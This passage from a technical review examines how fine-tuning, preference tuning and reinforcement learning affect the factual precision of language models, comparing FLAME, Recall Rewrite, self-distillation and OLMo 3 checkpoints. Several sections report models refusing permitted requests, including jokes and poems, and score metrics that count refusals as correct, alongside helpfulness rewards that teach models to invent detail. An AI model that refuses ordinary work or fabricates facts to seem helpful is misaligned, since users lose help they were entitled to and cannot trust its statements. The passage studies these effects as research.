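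Answer length could also explain the result on Qwen. In the original experiment, the mixed version's biographies contained about 18% fewer facts than the human-written version's. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the FLAME model's answers contained slightly more checkable facts than the human-trained model's. If FLAME's original advantage came partly from stopping earlier, that advantage would disappear once its answers were no longer shorter.

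The choice of checker could also have changed the size of the gap. Lin and colleagues scored with the LLaMA combination, and Becker and colleagues with GPT-4o mini. In the scores that Lage and Ostermann compiled for the 2023 biographies, Alpaca 13B's lead over Vicuna 7B ranges from 1.0 to 8.8 points, depending on the checker. A published gain of 4.8 points could likewise shrink if the same models were scored with a different checker.

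Chance may account for some of the rest. The biography test at 70B covers only 183 people, and Amatya and colleagues trained each version once. Their human-written version scored nine points higher than the original, although both teams followed nearly the same recipe. That difference is almost twice the effect Amatya's team was trying to reproduce.

None of the three teams checked the self-generated answers in FLAME, so filtering can't explain why the replications disagree with the original. Filtering is probably why *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* reports much larger gains, since choosing facts with the document filter instead of at random raised precision by 7 to 20 points across its nine cases.

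Becker and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. They had GPT-4o mini check Qwen's own answers against Wikipedia, remove unsupported claims and rewrite what was left. Training Qwen on the result gave scores of 78.3 on WildHallucinations and 39.9 on biographies, several points above both FLAME and training on the human-written answers. Part of the gain came from first asking Qwen for a longer draft, since the scores without that step were 76.8 and 36.7. On WildHallucinations, the full procedure produced a third fewer false facts than FLAME and nearly as many supported ones. On biographies, it produced half as many false facts but also over a quarter fewer supported ones.

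Filtering also works on text that people wrote. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* applied the internal filter to Wikipedia text in nine cases. It improved the results in eight of them, by 12 points for Mistral's biographies. In the ninth, Llama-2's biographies, the filter rejected every fact and left nothing to train on. In six of the eight, filtered Wikipedia text produced a more accurate model than randomly chosen facts from the model's own answers. The choice of facts therefore mattered more in those six cases than whether the model had written the text.

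## Finding and handling facts the base model does not know

FLAME is based on the idea that a training answer, whether written by a person or another model, does harm when it contains facts the base model never learned. To test this, researchers need to find out which facts a base model knows before fine-tuning.

### Four levels of knowledge

A base model may answer a question correctly after one prompt and wrongly after another, so a single try is weak evidence of what it knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) therefore ran PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, 170 times on each question. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a set of short questions generated from Wikidata, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is.

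They wrote ten prompts for each question, each with four randomly chosen examples of the same kind of question and their answers. For every prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more answers drawn at random from its probabilities. The results put each question into one of four levels:

| Level | Most probable answer, over ten prompts | Randomly drawn answers | Share of questions |
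|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Right at least once | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The Unknown label seems reliable. Gekhman and colleagues later fine-tuned models on a single level or on the natural mix, and none of these models answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. But labeling the whole dataset took more than 15 million model runs, and the procedure works only for questions with short answers.

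### What unknown facts do to known ones

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. None of the test questions appeared in training, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown questions rose.

A set with more Unknown questions also has fewer known ones, which could explain the loss. The researchers therefore removed the Unknown questions without replacing them. If they stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, removing these questions made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained with Unknown questions were clearly worse. The model learns unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the harm comes late. A simple formula describes accuracy during training well:

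accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

For a training set that is half known and half unknown to the model, the formula predicts that accuracy will fall by about four points between when the model has learned only the known half and when it has learned everything. Measured accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. It also fell, though by less, on kinds of questions that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founders of companies.

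Training on one level at a time gave a less expected result:

| Training questions | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

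After 50 passes of training on Unknown questions, the model got almost half of the HighlyKnown facts wrong. Training on MaybeKnown facts worked best, which suggests that practice on facts a model recalls only some of the time helps it recall similar ones. A filter that keeps only HighlyKnown facts would therefore remove useful examples.

These results come from one model, but there are similar results for others. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports that LLaMA 7B did best after training on known facts, worse after training on a mixture of known and unknown facts, and worst after training on unknown facts.

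### How unfamiliar examples shape a guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model does when it can't recall an answer. Suppose a training set contains the birth years of many cyclists the base model has never learned about. The model can't connect each name to its year, but it can lower the training penalty by giving high probability to the years that are common among those cyclists. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess", a single distribution of answers that fits the unfamiliar examples as well as possible without using the question:

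P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

Here sᵢ is the training answer to example i and L is the training penalty. They predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this distribution whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

To test the prediction, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. In another, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, while the second model's approached half B and half C.

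They repeated the test with short answers from TriviaQA. As the test questions became less familiar, a model trained on the right answer to every question gave more wrong answers, while a model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions said so more often. A model trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but without matching them to unfamiliar questions, abstained no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Adding refusals to the training data is therefore not enough to teach a model when to refuse.

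The same effect occurs in reward models. Kang and colleagues trained one on answers from GPT-3.5, some of which contained correct facts that the reward model didn't know. It then scored unfamiliar statements too highly. They trained a second reward model on answers from its own base model, Llama 2 7B, so its unfamiliar examples were mostly false and had low scores. Reinforcement learning raised the share of true facts in biographies from 47% to 53% with the first reward model and to 64% with the second.

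Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8% and stayed there after 50 passes. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at the early stopping point. If abstentions count as not correct, its accuracy across all questions was about 36%, below the 43.0% of the model that always answered.

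### Why known facts get lost

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first passes, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. A copy trained only on the known questions ended at 96%. Accuracy fell more on half-remembered facts (MaybeKnown questions), from about 64% to 43%.

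They reduced the loss with self-distillation. Despite the name, the model writes no training answers. The researchers train it for one pass on known questions, freeze a copy, and continue training on all the questions with an added penalty:

L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_task is the usual fine-tuning loss. L_distill grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets the weight of L_distill. With λ = 1, accuracy on known facts ended at 91%, about two points below the peak. The model learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary training.

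Freezing part of a language model during training keeps it from learning most new facts. The model's attention layers let each token draw on earlier ones, and its feed-forward layers hold much of its factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on known ones. Updating only the feed-forward layers was as harmful as updating everything. The method may not work for larger models, because according to an appendix to the paper, updating all the attention layers is not safe and only one component of them can remain trainable.

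Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes of the loss. The first is learned guessing. Training rewards an answer to every question, so the model may learn to answer whether or not it has stored the relevant fact. The second is limited capacity, in which new facts displace old ones because the network has little room left. The third is interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs the stored facts most similar to it.

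To separate these causes, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had name-like labels such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the name-like labels but by no more than four with the random identifiers. If limited capacity were the cause, the losses should have been similar.

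They also replaced one or two pieces of each name-like label with random characters. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 10.3 points for the full name-like labels, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 for random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of these labels had resembled those of real cities to a degree that followed the same order. The researchers explain this with a simplified model of memory in which each name corresponds to a vector k. Learning a fact about a new name changes the scores of the possible answers for an old name by

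change in score = η × a × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate, a depends on the answers, and the last term measures how much the two vectors overlap. If there is no overlap, the old fact is safe.

The experiment is stronger evidence against limited capacity than against learned guessing. A model could learn to guess only about strings that begin with "Loc_", while guesses about Bergadena could spread to Bergamo because the names look alike. The experiment also tested only facts the model already knew. Interference doesn't explain why a model invents a birth year for an obscure cyclist, and learned guessing still seems the more natural explanation.

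The model may also start to pay less attention to names. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) proves for a simplified case that training on lesser-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer. In the paper's experiments on Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, such training lowered factual accuracy by 5% to 10%, even though all the training facts were true.

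Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the birth year, death year, university and field of study of invented people. After training on new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name when answering. When all the facts of one type were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a few new facts did serious harm if the training set had no known facts of the same type. The overall share of unknown facts in a dataset may therefore be a poor guide to its risk. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to names and substantially reduced the errors.

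### Unknown facts in real training answers

Chat datasets mix facts with advice, stories and code, so results from short questions may not carry over to them. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 of Alpaca's model-written examples and tested it on 229 questions about facts the base model had known. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% after three passes through the data, then fell to 79.5% after five. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and at 86.0% when they updated only the attention layers.

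A model can therefore also lose known facts after training on model-written answers, though the evidence is thin. The 7.4-point fall amounts to 17 questions, and the final score is only six questions below the base model's. The researchers didn't train a version without the unknown facts, so something else in the later passes could have caused the fall.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared two model-written datasets in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*. Fine-tuning on Alpaca gave a FActScore of 42.4 on biographies, and GPT4-Alpaca gave 41.9. Replacing text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's thus barely changed precision.

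Choosing familiar examples made more difference. Si and colleagues had the base model answer each request several times, then measured how consistent its answers were and how many agreed with the training answer. They combined these measures with a general quality rating and kept the top 5% of Alpaca. The score rose to 50.3, with no refusals and slightly more facts per biography. However, three existing methods that select examples for quality reached 47.9 to 48.2 with 5% of the data, so most of the gain probably came from training on fewer or better examples, and only about two points from familiarity.

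In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about human-written answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on LFRQA, a set of long answers full of specialist detail. When they increased the amount of LFRQA from 10% to 100% of the dataset, the share of true claims fell from 56.5% to 50.2% on biographies and from 82.2% to 73.8% on names from WildHallucinations. This happened after only three passes, so stopping early may protect long answers less well than the short ones in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

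Wu and colleagues then split the training answers into claims and removed the quarter with the highest uncertainty, measured using the probabilities the base model assigned to the claims' wording. With the remaining claims, adding more data raised the share of true claims in the trained model's answers instead of lowering it. A larger quantity of training data therefore can't explain the original decline. However, GPT-4o rated the resulting model's answers as less helpful.

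The full method, UNIT, keeps the original answers and adds a closing note that lists the doubtful claims. It made little difference to how truthful the answers were. The notes scored between 50.5% and 54.7% at separating false claims from true ones, where chance is 50%, so a reader would gain little from them.

### Recall Rewrite on one claim

Becker and colleagues developed Recall Rewrite, which uses questions to test whether the base model can recall the factual claims in a training answer and removes those it can't. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini performs every step except answering the questions. It first splits the training answer into claims and keeps those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions, without testing them.

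Suppose that a human-written answer begins "Tomás Arrieta, born in 1971, was a Spanish cyclist." GPT-5 mini writes five questions about the claim that he was born in 1971, and the base model answers each twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The results might look like this:

| Question | Two answers from the base model | Judgement |
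|---|---|---|
| In what year was the cyclist Tomás Arrieta born? | 1968; 1971 | Contradicts; supports |
| What is Tomás Arrieta's year of birth? | 1974; 1969 | Both contradict |
| How old did Tomás Arrieta turn in 2001? | 27; 33 | Both contradict |
| In which decade was Tomás Arrieta born? | The 1970s; the 1970s | Neither |
| When was Tomás Arrieta born? | "I am not sure"; "in Spain" | Neither |

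A claim counts as known if it passes both of these tests:

- at least two questions receive a supporting answer
- no more than two questions receive a contradicting answer

Here only one question received a supporting answer and three received contradicting ones, so the claim fails both tests. If the base model recalled Tomás Arrieta's nationality and profession, GPT-5 mini rewrites the sentence as "Tomás Arrieta was a Spanish cyclist". If too little of an answer is left, a refusal replaces it, as happened with 302 of the 3,467 answers from OASST1.

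The procedure tests recall rather than truth. It removed the correct statement that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, because all ten answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined. Badly written questions can also cause the procedure to remove known facts. Nine of ten answers correctly gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania, but the questions also required the name of the city. Three answers named the wrong one, so the procedure removed the claim.

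### How much of the gain is abstention

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the rewritten OASST1 answers, the original answers, and a version filtered by Wu's uncertainty measure. The table gives the results for 500 biographies. The number of false facts and the last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| | Unaltered answers | Uncertainty filtering | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
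| Abstentions | 4 | 3 | 252 |
| Supported facts | 5,061 | 5,043 | 2,561 |
| False facts | About 9,000 | About 6,100 | About 2,000 |
| Share of stated facts supported | 36.0% | 45.1% | 56.2% |
| Score, abstentions fully supported | 34.1 | 43.1 | 76.4 |
| Score, abstentions left out | 33.6 | 42.8 | 52.4 |
| Score, abstentions as zero | 33.3 | 42.5 | 26.0 |

Recall Rewrite's published score of 76.4 is so high because each of its 252 abstentions counts as a perfect answer. Excluding the abstentions cuts the gain over the unaltered answers from 42 points to 19, and counting them as zero puts Recall Rewrite last.

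Even the share of supported facts overstates the method's benefit, because the model mostly declined to write about people it would have got wrong. Both it and the model trained on unaltered answers wrote biographies of the same 248 people. Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims per biography, and the other model averaged 14.7 and 15.6. About 56.3% of Recall Rewrite's claims were therefore true, compared with 48.5% of the other model's, a gain of about eight points. On WildHallucinations, where Recall Rewrite declined only 55 of 500 requests, the share of supported facts rose from 76.6% to 84.2% overall, and by about five points on the names that both models described.

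Most of the abstentions on biographies were sensible. In 224 of the 252 cases, fewer than 40% of the other model's claims were true, and its biography was mostly right in only one case. On WildHallucinations, 8 of the 55 refusals were for names that the other model described mostly correctly. One was the drug Lovenox, about which the other model made 21 claims, all of them true.

Many of the model's refusals come from examples in its training data. When Becker and colleagues limited these examples to 100, the model declined only 66 biographies, and the share of supported facts dropped to 43.9%, slightly below uncertainty filtering. Recall Rewrite's advantage over this simpler filter on biographies therefore depended on the extra refusals. It still kept a small lead on WildHallucinations, 82.8% to 81.2%.

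### The same answers with more or fewer known facts

To test the effect of unknown facts more directly, Becker and colleagues made three versions of a training set, all with the same requests. The share of factual claims in the answers that were known to the base model was 100% in one version, 50% in another and 0% in the third. Each version had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

| Known share of factual claims | Biographies: abstentions | Biographies: supported facts | Biographies: share supported | WildHallucinations: share supported |
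|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

In these experiments, what the base model already knew mattered more than who had written the training answers. Training only on claims the base model knew, instead of only on claims it didn't know, raised the share of supported facts in biographies by almost 13 points. All the claims came from the human-written answers in OASST1, so authorship can't explain the difference. Training the same base model on the mostly model-written Tülu 3 mixture instead of unaltered OASST1 had changed that share by less than two points.

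The refusal results fit Kang's findings. All the models were trained on the same 302 refusals, but only the one trained without unknown facts learned to decline often. The training data for the other two also included full answers to unfamiliar requests, which probably taught them to answer anyway.

However, the results don't closely follow the share of unknown facts. The 50% and 0% versions scored almost the same. About four-fifths of the factual claims in the unaltered OASST1 answers were known, yet these answers led to a lower share of supported facts in biographies (36.0%) than the version with no known claims. The unaltered answers were longer, GPT-5 mini had not rewritten them, and the set was larger and had none of the added refusals. At least one of these differences must also affect precision.

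### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in the resources they require and in what the user loses. RefuNQ is one test of whether models wrongly decline to answer. Half its questions are answerable, and half mention things that don't exist. With unaltered answers, the model declined 24% of the answerable questions, calculated from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report.

| Remedy | Cost | Lost detail | Wrongful abstention |
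|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | A set of test questions to find the best point | None found with short answers | None added |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 170 model runs per short question | Correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions | Not reported separately |
| Uncertainty filtering | GPT-4o splits and rebuilds each answer | Almost no supported facts lost in biographies, but less helpful answers in Wu's test | 32% |
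| Recall Rewrite | $44 for about 3,500 answers, plus ten base-model answers per factual claim | Half the supported facts in biographies and a quarter on WildHallucinations | 47% |
| Self-distillation | A frozen copy runs during training | Slightly fewer new facts learned | Not measured |
| Updating attention layers only | No extra model or labels | New facts hardly learned, and lower answer quality on Alpaca | Not measured |

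Recall Rewrite suits uses in which a false statement does more harm than a refusal. However, the trained model also refuses some requests that need no facts. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it declined 30 of 541 requests, most of them for jokes, poems and other creative writing. This came partly from the training data, because the rewriting step had replaced answers to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals. At the same price per answer, applying the method to the whole Tülu 3 mixture would cost about $12,000, excluding the cost of running the base model.

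Uncertainty filtering offers the better balance for users who want an answer. On biographies, it removed about a third of the false facts and almost none of the supported ones.

Self-distillation does not require a list of unknown facts, and Kaplan and colleagues applied it to the raw Alpaca training data. In a general test of answer quality, 52.3% of the self-distilled model's answers were preferred to reference answers, compared with 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. But Kaplan and colleagues tested its effect on facts only with short answers, so its effect on the precision of a biography is unknown.

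## What preference tuning and reinforcement learning change

After supervised fine-tuning, many developers use preference tuning, reinforcement learning or both. These stages can raise or lower factual precision, depending on which answers they reward.

### Why a reward for helpfulness adds false facts

Suppose a model writes two drafts in reply to "Tell me a bio of Tomás Arrieta":

- **Draft A:** "Tomás Arrieta was a Spanish cyclist who raced in the 1990s."
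- **Draft B:** "Tomás Arrieta, born in Bilbao in 1968, was a Spanish cyclist who raced in the 1990s and won the national title."

Wikipedia supports all three facts in draft A. Draft B repeats them and adds a birthplace, a birth year and a title, all of them wrong. A rater who doesn't check facts will probably prefer draft B because it has more detail. DPO treats the preferred draft as the winner and the other as the loser, and minimises

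loss = −log σ(β × m)

m = log [p(winner) / p_ref(winner)] − log [p(loser) / p_ref(loser)]

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole draft, and p_ref is the probability under the frozen copy. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the copy. Training starts with m = 0 because the model and the copy are identical. If training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, m rises to about 1.4 and the loss falls. The formula has no term for whether a draft is true, so with draft B as the winner, training makes the invented title more likely and may encourage the model to add similar details about other people.

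Lin and colleagues measured this effect while developing FLAME. They had Llama-2 70B, fine-tuned on human-written OASST1 answers, rate its own answers for how well they followed the request. They used these ratings to build the helpfulness pairs. After DPO on these pairs, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the new answers to the old ones 72.9% of the time. Biographies grew 22% longer, and their FActScore fell from 44.7 to 42.3. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each model's answers to those of the model trained on helpfulness pairs.

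| Llama-2 70B | Biographies: FActScore | Correct / wrong facts | Alpaca Fact: FActScore | FAVA: FActScore | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 27.1% |
| Then helpfulness pairs | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6 | 52.9 | – |
| Then factual pairs | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 40.8% |
| Then both kinds of pair | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 51.7% |
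| FLAME's mixed answers, then both kinds of pair | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 51.2% |
| Meta's Llama-2-Chat | 33.2 | 23.4 / 43.6 | 39.3 | 47.5 | 66.2% |

Training on the helpfulness pairs added 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 wrong ones to the average biography. Only about 30% of the extra facts were right, so precision fell. On Alpaca Fact, the same training added 6.2 correct facts and 5.6 wrong ones, and precision rose by three points. Longer answers therefore lower precision only when the model has few reliable facts left to add, which is more likely with obscure people.

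Llama-2-Chat, which Meta built from the same base model using human feedback, had the lowest precision on biographies. It gave slightly more correct facts than the model trained only on human-written answers, but 63% more wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo still preferred Llama-2-Chat's answers more often than those of any other model in the table. Meta also used its own supervised data, so the low score doesn't isolate the effect of the human feedback.

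### Preference pairs that reward supported facts

Making draft A the winner reverses the effect of training without changing the formula. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced this method in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people from a Llama model and scored every biography with FActScore. They then paired biographies of the same person and made the higher-scoring one in each pair the winner. A second version needed no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a Llama model, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one.

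| Llama-2 7B | Biographies: correct / wrong facts | Share correct | Medical answers: correct / wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Pairs scored by agreement | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |

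Training on the pairs scored against Wikipedia raised the number of correct facts and lowered the number of wrong ones, so the model did not improve merely by writing less. Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the preferred response in each pair and to grade the results, which could have exaggerated the gain. To check this, they had people grade biographies from the earlier Llama-1 model, and the share of correct facts rose from 58.2% to 84.6%.

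The 74.8% that Tian and colleagues measured for Llama-2-Chat can't be compared with the 33.2 that Lin and colleagues measured for a version ten times as large. Tian and colleagues asked for short biographies and tested only well-known people, while Lin and colleagues used people of widely varying fame.

Lin and colleagues applied the idea to a general chat model. They sampled several answers to each factual request and paired the answers with the highest and lowest shares of supported facts. They dropped pairs whose answers differed much in how well they followed the request. Training on these factual pairs alone raised the biography score from 44.7 to 47.1, but the model was less helpful than after training on helpfulness pairs. Training on both kinds of pair restored the helpfulness, with a biography score of 44.9.

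Part of the gain came from making fewer checkable claims. On Alpaca Fact and FAVA, the model trained on factual pairs alone wrote answers that were more than 20% longer than before but contained 20% to 24% fewer facts.

Preference pairs with more accurate winners don't always make the tuned model more accurate. In a pilot on Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues used biographies written with Wikipedia passages as winners and biographies written from memory as losers. FActScore fell from 35.7 to 23.5, and wrong facts rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. When both drafts came from the model's own memory and the winner was the one with the higher FActScore, the model's score rose from 37.9 to 41.6. As in the supervised half of the pilot, the passages probably taught the model to state details it couldn't recall.

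### Correcting existing preference data

Developers often start from preference data that someone else has collected, in which the winner may be the less accurate answer. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of a rater who prefers a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the plain answer "Canberra". They had GPT-4o-mini label every answer in such a dataset as factual or hallucinated, and swapped winner and loser wherever only the loser was factual. They also added pairs with invented errors and gave extra weight to pairs with a factual winner and a hallucinated loser:

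loss = −log σ(β × (m − λ))

In ordinary DPO, a pair has less influence on the model as m grows, because the model already favours the winner. Subtracting a large λ from m delays this. With λ = 100, the value Chaduvula and colleagues used, the pair keeps a strong influence until m approaches 100.

The tests covered seven open-weight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10. Ordinary DPO raised this rate in five of the seven models, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B. The corrected method lowered the rate to 8.2% in Qwen2-7B, and to below the starting point in every model except Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.0% with ordinary DPO, 3.6% with only the labels swapped, 3.2% with only the extra weight, and 0.8% with both.

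GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers it rates highly. A different kind of test, multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, gives smaller but consistent evidence. Qwen2.5-14B answered 50.0% of the questions correctly before this training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after the corrected method. Neither test counts the supported facts in an answer, so they don't show whether the models lost correct detail.

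### Reinforcement learning on long answers

Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of factual score directly as a reward. A model can raise its precision by writing less, so *Only Say What You Know* describes adding terms for detail and relevance when VeriScore is the reward. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) instead gives each request a checklist of information the answer should cover.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) charges a fixed cost for each claim:

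reward = Σ (z − ε), summed over the claims in the answer

Here z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and ε is the amount subtracted for each claim. With ε = 0.5, draft A about Tomás Arrieta earns 1.5 points and draft B earns none. A longer draft with eight correct claims out of ten would earn 3 points, more than draft A despite its lower precision. On average, a claim raises the reward only if its chance of being correct is greater than ε. The developer can therefore use ε to set how sure the model should be before it states something.

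### OLMo 3 at each stage of training

Most developers publish only the finished chat model, so outsiders can't measure the effect of each training stage. But the Allen Institute also released the intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo 3 models. Becker and colleagues tested the 7B Instruct model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, using 500 requests each time. The figures for false facts in the table are calculated from the published totals.

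| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Biographies: abstentions | Supported facts | False facts | Share supported | WildHallucinations: abstentions | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | About 10,500 | 30.7% | 7 | 77.9% |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | About 6,200 | 45.7% | 25 | 76.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | About 4,500 | 51.8% | 29 | 78.5% |

Most of the gain on biographies probably came from abstention. During the later stages, the model stopped writing about nearly half of the people, presumably those it knew least about. Its precision barely changed on WildHallucinations, where it declined few requests at any stage. That precision should have risen too if the later stages had made the model's recall more reliable in general.

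In the Qwen experiment with Recall Rewrite, leaving out the people whom the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe was alone enough to raise the other model's supported share by about 12 points. OLMo's share rose by 21 points, so selection on that scale would explain more than half of its gain. Comparing the checkpoints on the same people would show how much of the gain remains without this selection.

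Abstention explains only part of the change. The DPO checkpoint answered 191 fewer requests than the supervised one but gave more supported facts in total, and it wrote more about the people it did describe. Readers also benefited from the abstentions, since the final model produced fewer than half as many false facts as the supervised checkpoint. But the published FActScores, which rise from 34.7 to 72.4, exaggerate the improvement because refusals earn credit. If refusals count as zero, the score falls from 32.9 to 26.6.

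The model may have learned to decline from its preference data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built the reasoning version's preference pairs by taking each preferred response from Qwen3 32B and each rejected response from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct pairs used the same pool of requests with the reasoning mode turned off, plus multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. A tiny model probably invents biographies more often than a large one, so some pairs may have rewarded a refusal over an invention. Neither paper tests this explanation.

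The final stage, reinforcement learning, looks less favourable on short questions. Ettinger and colleagues report that the Instruct model's PopQA score rose from 16.5% to 20.7% after DPO, then fell to 14.1% after reinforcement learning. The 32B Instruct model and the 7B reasoning model also gained during DPO and lost some of the gain afterwards. Refusals earn nothing on PopQA, so greater caution could lower the score without any loss of knowledge.

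Alibaba's full Qwen 3 4B Instruct model is similarly cautious. It declined to write 243 of the 500 biographies in Becker and colleagues' test. Alibaba has not released the intermediate checkpoints, so it is unknown which training stage caused this.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers usually train reasoning models on mathematics and coding problems and reward correct final answers. Researchers disagree about how this affects factual reliability. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison in which one specified change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability under matched conditions. Whether such a trade-off exists remains an open question, because most studies compare whole systems that also differ in data and training method.

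*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* groups models by training method. The distilled models lost accuracy on average, but models trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gained accuracy.

| Training for reasoning | Comparison | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
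| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |

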